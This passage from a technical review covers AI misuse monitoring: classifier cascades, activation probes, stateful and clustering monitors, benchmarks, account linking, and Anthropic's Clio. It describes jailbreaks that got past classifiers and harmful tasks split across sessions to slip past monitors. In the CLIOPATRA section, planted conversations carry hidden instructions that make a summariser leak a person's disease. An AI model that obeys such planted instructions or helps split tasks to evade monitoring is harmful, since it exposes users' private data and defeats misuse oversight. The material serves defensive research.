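| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell by a large amount. The evidence for better protection is weaker because the vulnerability rates are based on so few discoveries. If the final system were as easy to break as the oldest one, red-teamers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, they would find one or none almost half the time.

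Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave red-teamers practice questions with the marking scheme. These changes probably made an attacker's job easier. If so, the newer systems are better than the raw rates suggest. The systems also guarded different models, but the researchers believe this mattered little because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

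Whether a long search finds a successful attack may depend on who is searching. In the bounty programme for the two-stage cascade, nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. During development, software bugs in the surrounding system had also let attacks through, and testing the classifier alone would not have revealed those bugs.

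Readers also cannot calculate recall from the vulnerability rate. The final system's rate of 0.005 per thousand does not mean that it misses one harmful request in 200,000, because the attempts include every failed experiment, and an attack that extracts answers to four of the eight questions does not count as high-risk. A real misuser might need only one answer. But many misusers will ask directly for what they want rather than spend 30 hours disguising the request, and a monitor might catch nearly all of them.

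Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but their own version of that older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it. These small differences may mean nothing, because Anthropic measured the other three systems on different traffic, in their first week of real use.

The researchers sometimes treat this refusal rate as a false positive rate, but it also counts refusals of real misuse, so it is only an upper limit on the false positive rate. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the final system would have refused about 50. If 40 of those were real attempts to get weapons information, the false positive rate would be about 0.01%. To find the actual rate, somebody would have to read the flagged exchanges and publish how many were real attempts.

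### From weapons to hacking

A good result on weapons questions does not carry over to fraud or harassment. The classifiers learned from a constitution about weapons, and the marking scheme measures how much technical detail an attacker extracts, which a scam email doesn't need. Whether a short message is harassment may depend on who receives it and how many came before, which the exchange doesn't show. People also often ask for persuasive emails and angry messages for ordinary reasons, while few have an innocent need for detailed instructions on making a nerve agent.

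Hacking has some of the same problem, because a company looking for holes in its own software asks much the same questions as an attacker would. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose this subject partly for that reason in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that check only the prompt for requests to help with cyberattacks.

Their main difficulty was with long prompts, such as an entire codebase pasted in by a programmer. Training probes on such prompts cost over ten times as much, so the researchers trained on short ones. Probes that did well on short prompts then did badly on long ones. Averaging across tokens is part of the problem, because 50 harmful tokens in a 50,000-token prompt get only a thousandth of the weight. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, flagged too many harmless long prompts.

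The team's MultiMax probe looks for the most suspicious token instead:

score = sum over h of the largest value of v(h) · y(j) among all tokens j

In this formula, y(j) is a processed version of the activations at token j, and each v(h) is a separate list of learned weights. The probe takes the largest value for each list, so harmless tokens cannot dilute harmful ones, but it is also sensitive to one-token spikes, the problem that Anthropic's smoothing addresses. Another of Google's designs takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

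Unlike Anthropic's cascade, Google's lets the probe's decision stand when the probe is confident either way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reads only the uncertain prompts. With Flash reading about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error score than the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The score counts false positives most heavily, so a provider more worried about missed attacks might rank the monitors differently.

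Google has since used what it learned to put probes into Gemini's public services. But Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the monitor. An attacker who can keep trying will probably get through eventually, which is one reason to monitor the account as well as the prompt.

Reflection AI, another model developer, reported stronger results in November 2026. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe, built for the company's Beam model, that reads both the user's requests and the model's work as an agent, including tool use. Unlike a simple linear probe, it carries a running summary of the conversation from token to token, so the same command can score differently depending on what came before. It has only about 350,000 adjustable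 numbers.

The team also changed the labels by having a language model divide each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and label each chunk separately. A session might contain a harmful request, a refusal and then some legitimate debugging, and only the request should raise the probe's score. If each conversation had a single label, the test would not count it as a mistake when a probe also flagged the refusal.

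The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a separate language model that read the text, detected 72.7%. The researchers set both monitors to flag no more than 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. Integrating the probe into software for running models slowed the model's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users and one extra graphics processor.

The precision formula cannot combine the 5% limit with the 93.1% figure, because the first is a share of whole sessions and the second is a share of chunks. A service that wrongly flagged one session in 20 would be close to unusable. The rate in ordinary use should be lower, since the harmless sessions in the validation set were deliberately difficult, but the test does not show how much lower.

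A language model produced the labels for both training and testing, so the 93.1% measures agreement with that model's judgement. Chunks on which its reasoning could lead to either verdict received no label and did not count in the test. These chunks would be the most likely to appear in the work of both security professionals and intruders, and a live monitor has to classify them anyway.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks on Beam that the security company Gray Swan had developed. They estimate that the probe would have reduced the attackers' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. In real use, though, attackers would change their approach after a block, as those testing Anthropic's system did, and a replay cannot capture this. Blocking at the end of a response may also be too late if the model has already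 run a harmful command.

### Testing the classifiers with the model

A provider's classifiers work alongside the model's own refusals. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card that it scans certain conversations in real time and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI's biology monitoring has also used a cascade. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage checks only whether a conversation is about biology, and a monitor that uses more compute then looks for harm. This topic filter does not have to recognise disguised intentions, but it will send a lot of ordinary biology homework to the second stage.

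Testers who attack the complete system may not be able to tell which layer stopped them. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, avoided this problem before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra by testing several versions that had the same underlying model but different safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes one task that measured whether the model would refuse to help people evade screening.

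All versions with the full safeguards refused every request, but an early version with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused. The model's own refusals were therefore weak on this task, and the classifiers had probably made this hard to see. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

This fix was useful to OpenAI because the model would otherwise have refused few requests from a user who got past the classifiers. But refusing every request on one task does not establish the classifiers' recall for biology as a whole. A system could also get the same result by refusing most biology questions, so such a test needs a matching set of harmless questions from people who work in biology.

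## Controlled tests of monitors that follow a user or compare accounts

A web developer might ask a model for a login page on Monday and an email about resetting passwords on Thursday, and a phisher needs the same two things. A monitor that reads one exchange at a time will find nothing wrong with either request, because the harm comes from combining them. To catch it, a provider needs a stateful monitor, which uses a record of earlier requests to judge the current one.

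Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much more help people get when they split a harmful task. They gave nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google two tasks, making a phishing kit and making an incendiary device. They sent each task in a single prompt, in successive messages of one conversation, or in pieces across separate sessions. A language model graded the combined results against a checklist, and an attempt counted as a success if it earned at least half the points. Over 1,080 runs, the success rate was 18.7% for single prompts, 26% for one conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions. Two of the models showed no meaningful increase.

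Investigators have found real campaigns spread over multiple sessions, but only a controlled test can show how many such campaigns a monitor would miss.

### Remembering what one account has asked

The simplest stateful monitor rereads a user's latest requests whenever a new one arrives. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this design and a better one. The researchers had a language model write questions about biology and hacking, and kept the roughly 1% that were too hard for weak models and refused by Claude. A weak model then split each question into smaller, innocent-looking ones. For comparison, the researchers also split questions from an older dataset that strong models answer freely. A monitor had to identify which of the small questions came from the refused ones.

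Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, did little better than guessing when it read the small questions one at a time. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, was 0.60. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Training on a fifth of the examples raised the AUC to 0.76. The trained version scored 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into answering an entire forbidden question at once.

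A rolling window gives the classifier the user's last few dozen requests together. The window has to stay below 100 requests because the classifier can read only a limited amount of text at once. This method worked well when about half of a user's requests were harmful. But most people use one account for many things, and old requests drop out of the window. Suppose 4 of a user's 400 requests belong to a harmful project and are spread evenly through the history. A window of 90 will hold at most one of them, so it gives the classifier no more evidence of the project than that request would alone.

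The better design keeps a user's most suspicious requests instead of the latest ones. The classifier scores each request as it arrives, and the monitor stores up to 30 of the highest-scoring ones in a buffer. A language model then reads the buffer, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user as harmful or harmless. The provider refuses all later requests from a user labeled harmful. This design needs little extra storage or computation, since the provider stores a short list and makes one extra call to a model.

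The simulated users had histories of 10 to 400 requests. With the buffer, the trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86, presumably because it is better at identifying what 30 separate questions have in common. Precision still fell as the harmful share of a user's history shrank.

This is probably because the buffer would often lose the requests it was meant to keep, according to a rough calculation. In the example of 4 harmful requests among 400, all four stay in the buffer only if no more than 26 of the other 396 score higher. At an AUC of 0.76, about 24% of the harmless requests, or roughly 95, would score higher than a harmful one on average. Real users should be easier to monitor, since their questions about recipes and holidays would score far lower than the harmless science questions in this test, though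 a working biologist's questions might not.

Isak and Dressman tested a similar buffer of 20 messages against their own monitor, Magnet, which records what a user has obtained instead of what the user asked. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads the main model's answers and marks every component they contain, which produces a row of ones and zeros. Magnet combines the rows from all n sessions:

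V = v(1) OR v(2) OR … OR v(n)

Here v(1) is the row for the first session, and V has a one for every component that has appeared in any session. Magnet flags the account when V covers a chosen fraction of the components for any one attack. Isak and Dressman prefer to use answers rather than requests as evidence, because users can claim any purpose, while the answers show what the users received.

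The test used 336 scenarios, including real ChatGPT conversations. The counts in this table assume an even split of 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios, which is consistent with the published percentages.

| Monitor | Harmful scenarios flagged | Harmless scenarios flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Buffer of 20 messages | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 | 72.0% | 94.5% |
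| Magnet | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 | 75.0% | 95.5% |

Both stateful designs caught far more than the monitor that read each session alone. They differed by only five scenarios, too few to rank them. But in a harder test aimed at the buffer's limited size, the buffer's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73%.

Magnet's precision would be much lower on live traffic than in this test. If 1 user in 1,000 were assembling something harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 2%. Long-standing customers might be wrongly flagged even more often, because V can only grow. Over a year, an honest web developer could collect a login form, an email template and hosting instructions for three different clients. Magnet also can't detect an attack whose components nobody has listed.

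### Comparing accounts as requests arrive

A buffer for each account doesn't help when the pieces of a task arrive under different accounts. A provider could group all its stored conversations by subject and look for suspicious groups, as Anthropic's Clio does, but regrouping everything for each new request would take far too long to stop an attack in progress. Brown and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on stateful online monitoring, built a monitor that updates the groups as requests arrive. It handles each request in four steps:

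1. **Score.** A standard monitor, which is a language model that reads only the current conversation, rates it from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).
2. **Embed.** Another model turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers. Conversations on similar subjects get similar lists.
3. **Assign to a cluster.** The system compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster and adds the conversation to the closest one. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
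4. **Escalate.** When a cluster holds enough evidence, a language model reads the current conversation alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster, then allows or refuses the request.

The third step picks the cluster j with the largest value of

e · c(j)

where e is the embedding of the new conversation and c(j) is the centre of cluster j. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, so the value is high when the lists are alike.

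A request reaches the fourth step if its own score is high but not high enough for outright refusal, or if several moderate scores accumulate in its cluster. In the second case, the system adds up the cluster's k highest scores and escalates if the total reaches a threshold and at least k earlier conversations each met a minimum score. Suppose k is 3, the threshold is 1.5 and the minimum score is 0.4. Three conversations from three accounts that score 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 add up to 1.65, so the language model reads them together, though none scored high enough to be escalated alone. The model is instructed to give more weight to related evidence from different sessions than to repetition within one.

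The computing cost of each request is roughly

standard monitor + (d × M + M log M) + q × C

where d is the length of an embedding, M is the number of clusters, C is the cost of the final language-model check, and q is 1 if the request escalates and 0 if it doesn't. The middle term covers comparing the request with the clusters and sorting the results. If a provider had a million stored conversations in 5,000 clusters, it would make 5,000 comparisons for each new request instead of a million. In the researchers' tests, about 99% of requests saw almost no added delay. The slowest 1% or so included those that had to wait for the final check.

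Brown and colleagues tested the monitor by hiding their split-up hacking attacks among recordings of coding agents and web chats, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. They ran 50 attack tasks five times, using a new set of harmless conversations each time.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
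| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering, range of settings | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With the larger background, clustering caught 65.8% of campaigns, compared with 55% for the standard monitor at the same false positive rate. To catch 85%, it had to refuse fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the standard monitor. It also caught attacks sooner. At its more sensitive setting, the researchers' measure of slow detections was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns.

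Brown and colleagues report that the advantage shrinks as the amount of harmless traffic becomes very large. The table doesn't show this directly, because the gap between the two monitors is about 11 percentage points with the larger background and 6 to 12 with the smaller one, at different false positive rates. Both monitors did catch fewer campaigns at the lower false positive rate used with the larger background. A shrinking advantage is plausible because more harmless traffic puts more unrelated conversations in every cluster. A large provider may see many thousands of harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the benefit in real use could be much smaller than in this test.

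The false positive rate is also high for a real service. At 1.47%, a provider would wrongly refuse nearly 1.5 million of every 100 million conversations. The harmless traffic in the test was probably easier to recognise than some of what a provider sees. The researchers' test policy forbade exercises in which security students break into practice systems, and the monitor mostly had to distinguish these from ordinary programming, which is easier than distinguishing a criminal from a professional security tester.

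Recall here is measured by campaign and the false positive rate by conversation, so the published figures are compatible with a wide range of precision. In the researchers' example, there are 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly refuse about 400. If the 272 conversations made up 50 campaigns and the monitor caught 33 of them, its precision would be about 8% with one conversation flagged in each of the 33, and about 31% with every conversation in them flagged.

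Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs and exposed two faults. The monitor sometimes put related requests in separate clusters, which delayed the final check, and it kept ambiguous conversations in a cluster's memory for too long, which caused false positives. The researchers changed it to compare each request with several related clusters and to remove duplicates from the stored evidence.

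The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, though it was not designed to. People trying to break a model's safeguards tend to reuse versions of the same attempt, even after switching accounts, so their attempts end up in the same clusters. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated across sessions. Within a single conversation, added length soon stopped improving detection. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

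This design affects privacy more than a per-account buffer does. To judge one person's request, the final check reads other people's conversations, and most of those people have probably done nothing wrong. The provider has to keep that text, which rules out the strictest forms of zero data retention. An innocent user can also be denied an answer because of what strangers asked.

### When a flag comes too early

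Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) argue in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that a monitor can flag a conversation too early, before there is anything harmful to stop, whereas Brown and colleagues treat earlier detection as better. Their University of Oxford benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Some show a user splitting a harmful task into ordinary-looking requests. Others show prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction comes from an outside source, such as an email the agent reads. Most of the rest show harmless tasks or refusals by the agent. Each transcript is a single conversation, so the benchmark does not test whether a monitor can follow a user across sessions or accounts.

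For every harmful transcript, the researchers define a harm window:

W = [E, X]

E is the first message in which the agent commits to doing something harmful. X is the agent's first tool call once it has committed to the overall harmful goal, and this call normally achieves that goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between E and X, inclusive.

One transcript has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It later collects passwords, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. The harm window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag on message 1 would interrupt a user who had only asked for information about a company, and a flag on message 71 would come after the agent had sent the data.

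The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations and allowed each to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. This table shows how five of the configurations, all using Google's Gemma 4 26B as the monitoring model, did on split-up tasks.

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
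| The whole conversation so far | The combined intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations selected from the conversation | How suspicious the agent is | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| Messages from the user and tools | The chance of a harmful goal | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |

The monitor with the highest AUC put its first flag in the window only about one time in six. AUC and recall depend on whether a monitor ever gives a transcript a high score, so a flag on the second message counts as much as a flag on the fortieth. Nearly all the lost credit came from early flags. The researchers looked at 21 of these and found that many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one came before anything harmful had appeared.

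Some of the early flags came just before the window started. The monitor that rated the combined intent of the tasks also scored the user's messages, and it often flagged the request just before the agent agreed to it. After an adjustment for this, it did about as well as the version that rated only the agent's actions. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points without changing their ranking.

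Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on what the provider does with it. If the flag stops the conversation, the provider has refused someone on a guess, and many people who open with the same requests have no harmful plan. An early flag could be useful if it only adds the conversation to a list for closer review. A provider using a stateful monitor of accounts has the same choice between refusal and review each time the monitor adds a request to a user's record.

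The benchmark's refusals raise a similar question. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful transcripts up to a certain point and then had the agent refuse to continue. With most of the monitoring models, the monitors that rated the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies in which it refused at E. The researchers count those flags as false positives because the agent did no harm. That is reasonable for a monitor meant to stop the agent, but a provider looking for misusers may want to know about someone whose harmful requests keep being refused, since that person may try again elsewhere.

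The exact scores are somewhat uncertain. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tools' outputs, and language models marked where the harm began. When two different models marked the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message 67.5% of the time. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same data they used for the results. Choosing them on separate data lowered the Gemma monitor's window scores by about 12 percentage points on average. Few providers could interrupt 10% of harmless conversations. These limitations don't explain the large gap between recall and well-timed flags, which appeared with monitoring models from several developers.

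### What it costs to link accounts

A provider that can't tell which accounts belong together can still compare the requests they send. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built TwinGate, a monitor that does not use account, address or session information. They trained one of its two embedding models to give similar embeddings to requests that serve the same harmful purpose, even if the requests look unrelated. The other model measures how similar requests are in subject, which keeps the monitor from treating everyone who asks about the same subject as working together. On a dataset of 3.62 million requests, TwinGate had a recall above 76% and a false positive rate below 0.2%.

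These are strong results, but in the tests three language models split up harmful requests from public lists of forbidden tasks. Criminals may divide their work differently. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a provider that cannot link accounts cannot tell from records of requests alone who combined the answers.

The missing evidence has to come from outside the requests. Isak and Dressman suggest payment details, device fingerprints (combinations of settings that identify a particular computer or phone), login tokens and internet addresses. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest stronger identity or payment checks, which would make disposable accounts more expensive. They also note that banks already have to verify their customers, and that AI providers might one day build on those checks.

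Users supply an internet address without any effort, but a household, an office or a whole university may share one. If a provider treats everyone behind it as one user, the chance of a false flag rises with each person. The invented monitor from earlier had a 39% chance of wrongly flagging a user who had 1,000 conversations in a year. If the provider links four such users, the chance that at least one is wrongly flagged is about 86%, and a ban would apply to all four.

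Device fingerprints are more specific, but they let a company recognise people who never gave their names and may not know it is tracking them. Payment cards identify a payer more reliably, but requiring a card would shut out people who don't have one or can't afford a subscription, and a stolen card would point to the wrong person.

Identity documents link accounts to a person most reliably, but they also intrude most on privacy. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and violent partners, and a verified account attaches their legal name to those conversations. A data breach or court order could then reveal far more than it would about an anonymous account. Some people have no valid documents, and others, such as a journalist's source, have good reasons to stay anonymous. These users would lose access or take a real risk to keep it, while a well-funded criminal group could pay other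 people to register.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials. In principle, these could let a user prove that a trusted body has checked their identity without telling the AI provider who they are. A provider could then limit how many accounts each person opens. But someone would have to issue the credentials, and people who could not get one would still be shut out.

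Following users and comparing accounts is harder when people reach a model through a business customer's product. Even if the business passes on an identifier for each user, the same person may have a different identifier at another company. Linking these identifiers more reliably would require businesses to share information about their own customers, many of whom may not know which AI provider handles their requests.

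Sun, Zhao and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims success for a stateful monitor should say whether it accumulates evidence by account, by cluster or across all traffic, and explain why that grouping should match the people who share answers. They should also report what it takes to get a new identity. A monitor tested on users with one account each may do much worse on a service where opening another takes a minute and an email address.

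## Estimates of misuse from live traffic

A provider has to study its live traffic to find out how much misuse there is among real users, because controlled tests can't show this. That traffic can include millions of private messages a day, so the provider has language models summarise the conversations and gives staff the summaries.

### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic's system works through a sample of conversations:

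1. **Extract facets.** A facet is one attribute of a conversation, such as its length or the task the user wants done. Ordinary software counts the messages. For facets that need judgement, a language model reads the conversation and writes a short answer, leaving out private details.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns each answer into an embedding, the kind of number list described in the previous section.
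3. **Cluster.** An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each embedding to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
4. **Describe.** A language model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
5. **Arrange.** Clio sorts thousands of small clusters under a few dozen broad headings, so that an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to "formulaic content for search engines".

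Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost an estimated $49 in 2024. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats, Clio put 94% in the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test measured sorting by topic, and recognising a harmful purpose may be harder.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. Another model then removes any remaining summaries that contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final summaries of 5,000 conversations.

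For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum cluster size and final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that employees get no access to raw conversations, but this promise covers only the research use.

### Coordinated accounts and classifier errors

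Clio's most useful discoveries about misuse came from similarities between accounts. In one large cluster, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic's investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Another group of accounts used an identical, complex prompt to get sexual role-play, and a third was reselling access to Claude. Text-matching software would have missed several of these because the wording varied. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone because of a cluster alone, so staff read some of the conversations before acting.

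Anthropic also used Clio before the 2024 US elections to look for unexpected kinds of misuse. Most of the election activity it removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules prohibited, such as writing campaign material.

Clio can also help find mistakes in a provider's other monitors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally matched, with a correlation of 0.71, so the researchers looked at the clusters where they differed.

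The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain personal details that a stalker might collect. They also wrongly flagged security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an "uncensored" novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

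Those two percentages do not measure recall, because some conversations in each cluster may have broken no rule. The comparison also left out other classifiers that Anthropic runs. Because the researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, they could not find misuse that both Claude and the classifiers missed.

### Summaries of one user's activity

Clio looks for patterns across many users. To study a single user, Sumers and colleagues had a language model summarise each of the user's exchanges in a few hundred tokens, including what the user seemed to want and what happened as a result. A model can then read hundreds of these summaries together and write a report on the user's overall activity. The report rates how harmful the activity appears and cites exchanges for a human reviewer to check.

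Anthropic used this method to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer, which it launched in October 2024. Staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough to do so. The reports on whole users were harder to check. A reviewer read the original exchanges only if a report looked worrying, starting with those it cited and adding a random sample of the others, so this check would not reveal misuse that the summaries had made look harmless.

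The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, even though such attempts were not on its list of harms to look for. Apart from the work of known red-teamers, the worst misuse Anthropic had found by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

### Outside researchers

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let outsiders use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) presents early results from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each institution designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 and received cluster descriptions and counts but no conversations.

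The three groups were studying collaboration, emotions and productivity, but some of their clusters described prohibited uses of Claude. Anthropic shared and published most of these with the rest of the data. It removed or edited clusters that explained how users had got around its safeguards. These made up less than 5% of clusters in each study.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the descriptions of published clusters tend to exaggerate harm. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one in all of them. Clio's instructions also favour descriptions that state harm clearly, so ordinary legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice". Cluster sizes are unreliable too, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to measure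 how common a harm is with a fixed-category classifier instead of clusters, and to use clusters to help explain what each category contains.

### The CLIOPATRA attack

Clio's privacy protections depend partly on language models following Anthropic's instructions, but users can also put instructions in their conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used such instructions to extract private information from Clio's summaries.

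Suppose an attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease the person discussed with Claude. If Clio discards clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 that mention the same age, gender and symptom. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions for the first model to copy the text unchanged and for the summarising model to include the medical history. If the person's conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a summary. The attacker then searches the published summaries for the person's details.

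Annamalai and colleagues tested this on their own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system. They targeted 100 synthetic medical conversations, each mixed with 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly guessed the disease 22% of the time from the age, gender and symptom alone. In the table, the attacker uses this guess when the summaries don't help, except in the last two columns, where it gives no answer.

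| Models running Clio | Correct, using a text search | Correct, using a language model | Answered without guessing | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |

Claude gave the best protection, but whenever the attacker found an answer in its summaries, it was right. Larger samples made the attack harder. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of diseases found without guessing fell from 26% in a sample of 1,000 conversations to 8% in 10,000 and 2% in 100,000.

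Across the four model families, the attack produced 163 summaries that revealed the person's disease, and the model that checks summaries for privacy rejected none of them. It gave the best possible privacy rating to more than half of them, often because they contained no names. An attacker can also disguise the disclosure, for example by making the summary describe a request to "write a paper about link between covid-19 and disease X", where X is the person's disease.

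Anthropic considers planted conversations impractical. It announces the dates a study covers only afterwards, takes a random sample from a very large volume of traffic, and has staff review each summary before outsiders see it. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London also spent two weeks at Anthropic's request trying to identify users from the clusters it was about to publish, and they could not. But they worked from finished clusters, so they could not test whether planting conversations would work. Annamalai and colleagues argue that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details in advance, and that people who misuse Claude already send it enormous numbers of conversations.

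Random sampling is probably the best of these protections. If a study included 1% of conversations, an attacker would have to plant about 4,900 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would still have a 99% chance of being left out. Most users are fairly safe from this attack mainly because it takes so much effort; the models can't be relied on to remove private information.

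The same weakness could affect misuse monitoring. Someone planning fraud might add instructions telling the summariser to describe the conversation as homework. Annamalai and colleagues did not test this, but Sumers and colleagues kept their summariser's exact instructions secret to make attacks on it harder.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about any one conversation. A system provides it by adding random noise, so that for any set of possible results S,

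Pr(S with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × Pr(S without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Ignoring δ, an ε of 1 means that including a conversation can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

*Urania* (2025) describes a system that summarises conversations much as Clio does, but with a differential privacy guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues attacked it with ε set to 25 and 50. With Claude models, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right at 25 and 65% at 50, compared with 100% for Clio. The noise helped because it sometimes led Urania to name a disease that nobody in the cluster had mentioned. With Qwen models and an ε of 50, every confident answer was right. Even an ε of 25 is a very weak guarantee, since changing one record can make a result up to about 72 billion times as likely.

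Stronger settings would make the summaries less useful, and Urania already covers fewer topics than a system without noise. Its guarantee also applies to individual conversations, so a person who has discussed an illness 20 times gets less protection. Differential privacy suits published research better than safety investigations because it hides small groups of conversations, and investigators may be looking for a small group of coordinated accounts.

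### Published estimates

To measure how common a problem is, providers usually run a classifier with fixed categories on a sample of traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave some of the best-known figures, which concern users in distress, not misuse:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
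| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The shares of users are higher than the shares of messages because one message is enough to count a person for the whole week. In the second row, the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the user figure includes only explicit signs of planning or intent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 conversation in 300. That rate can't be compared directly with either column because it counts conversations rather than messages or users, and uses a broader definition.

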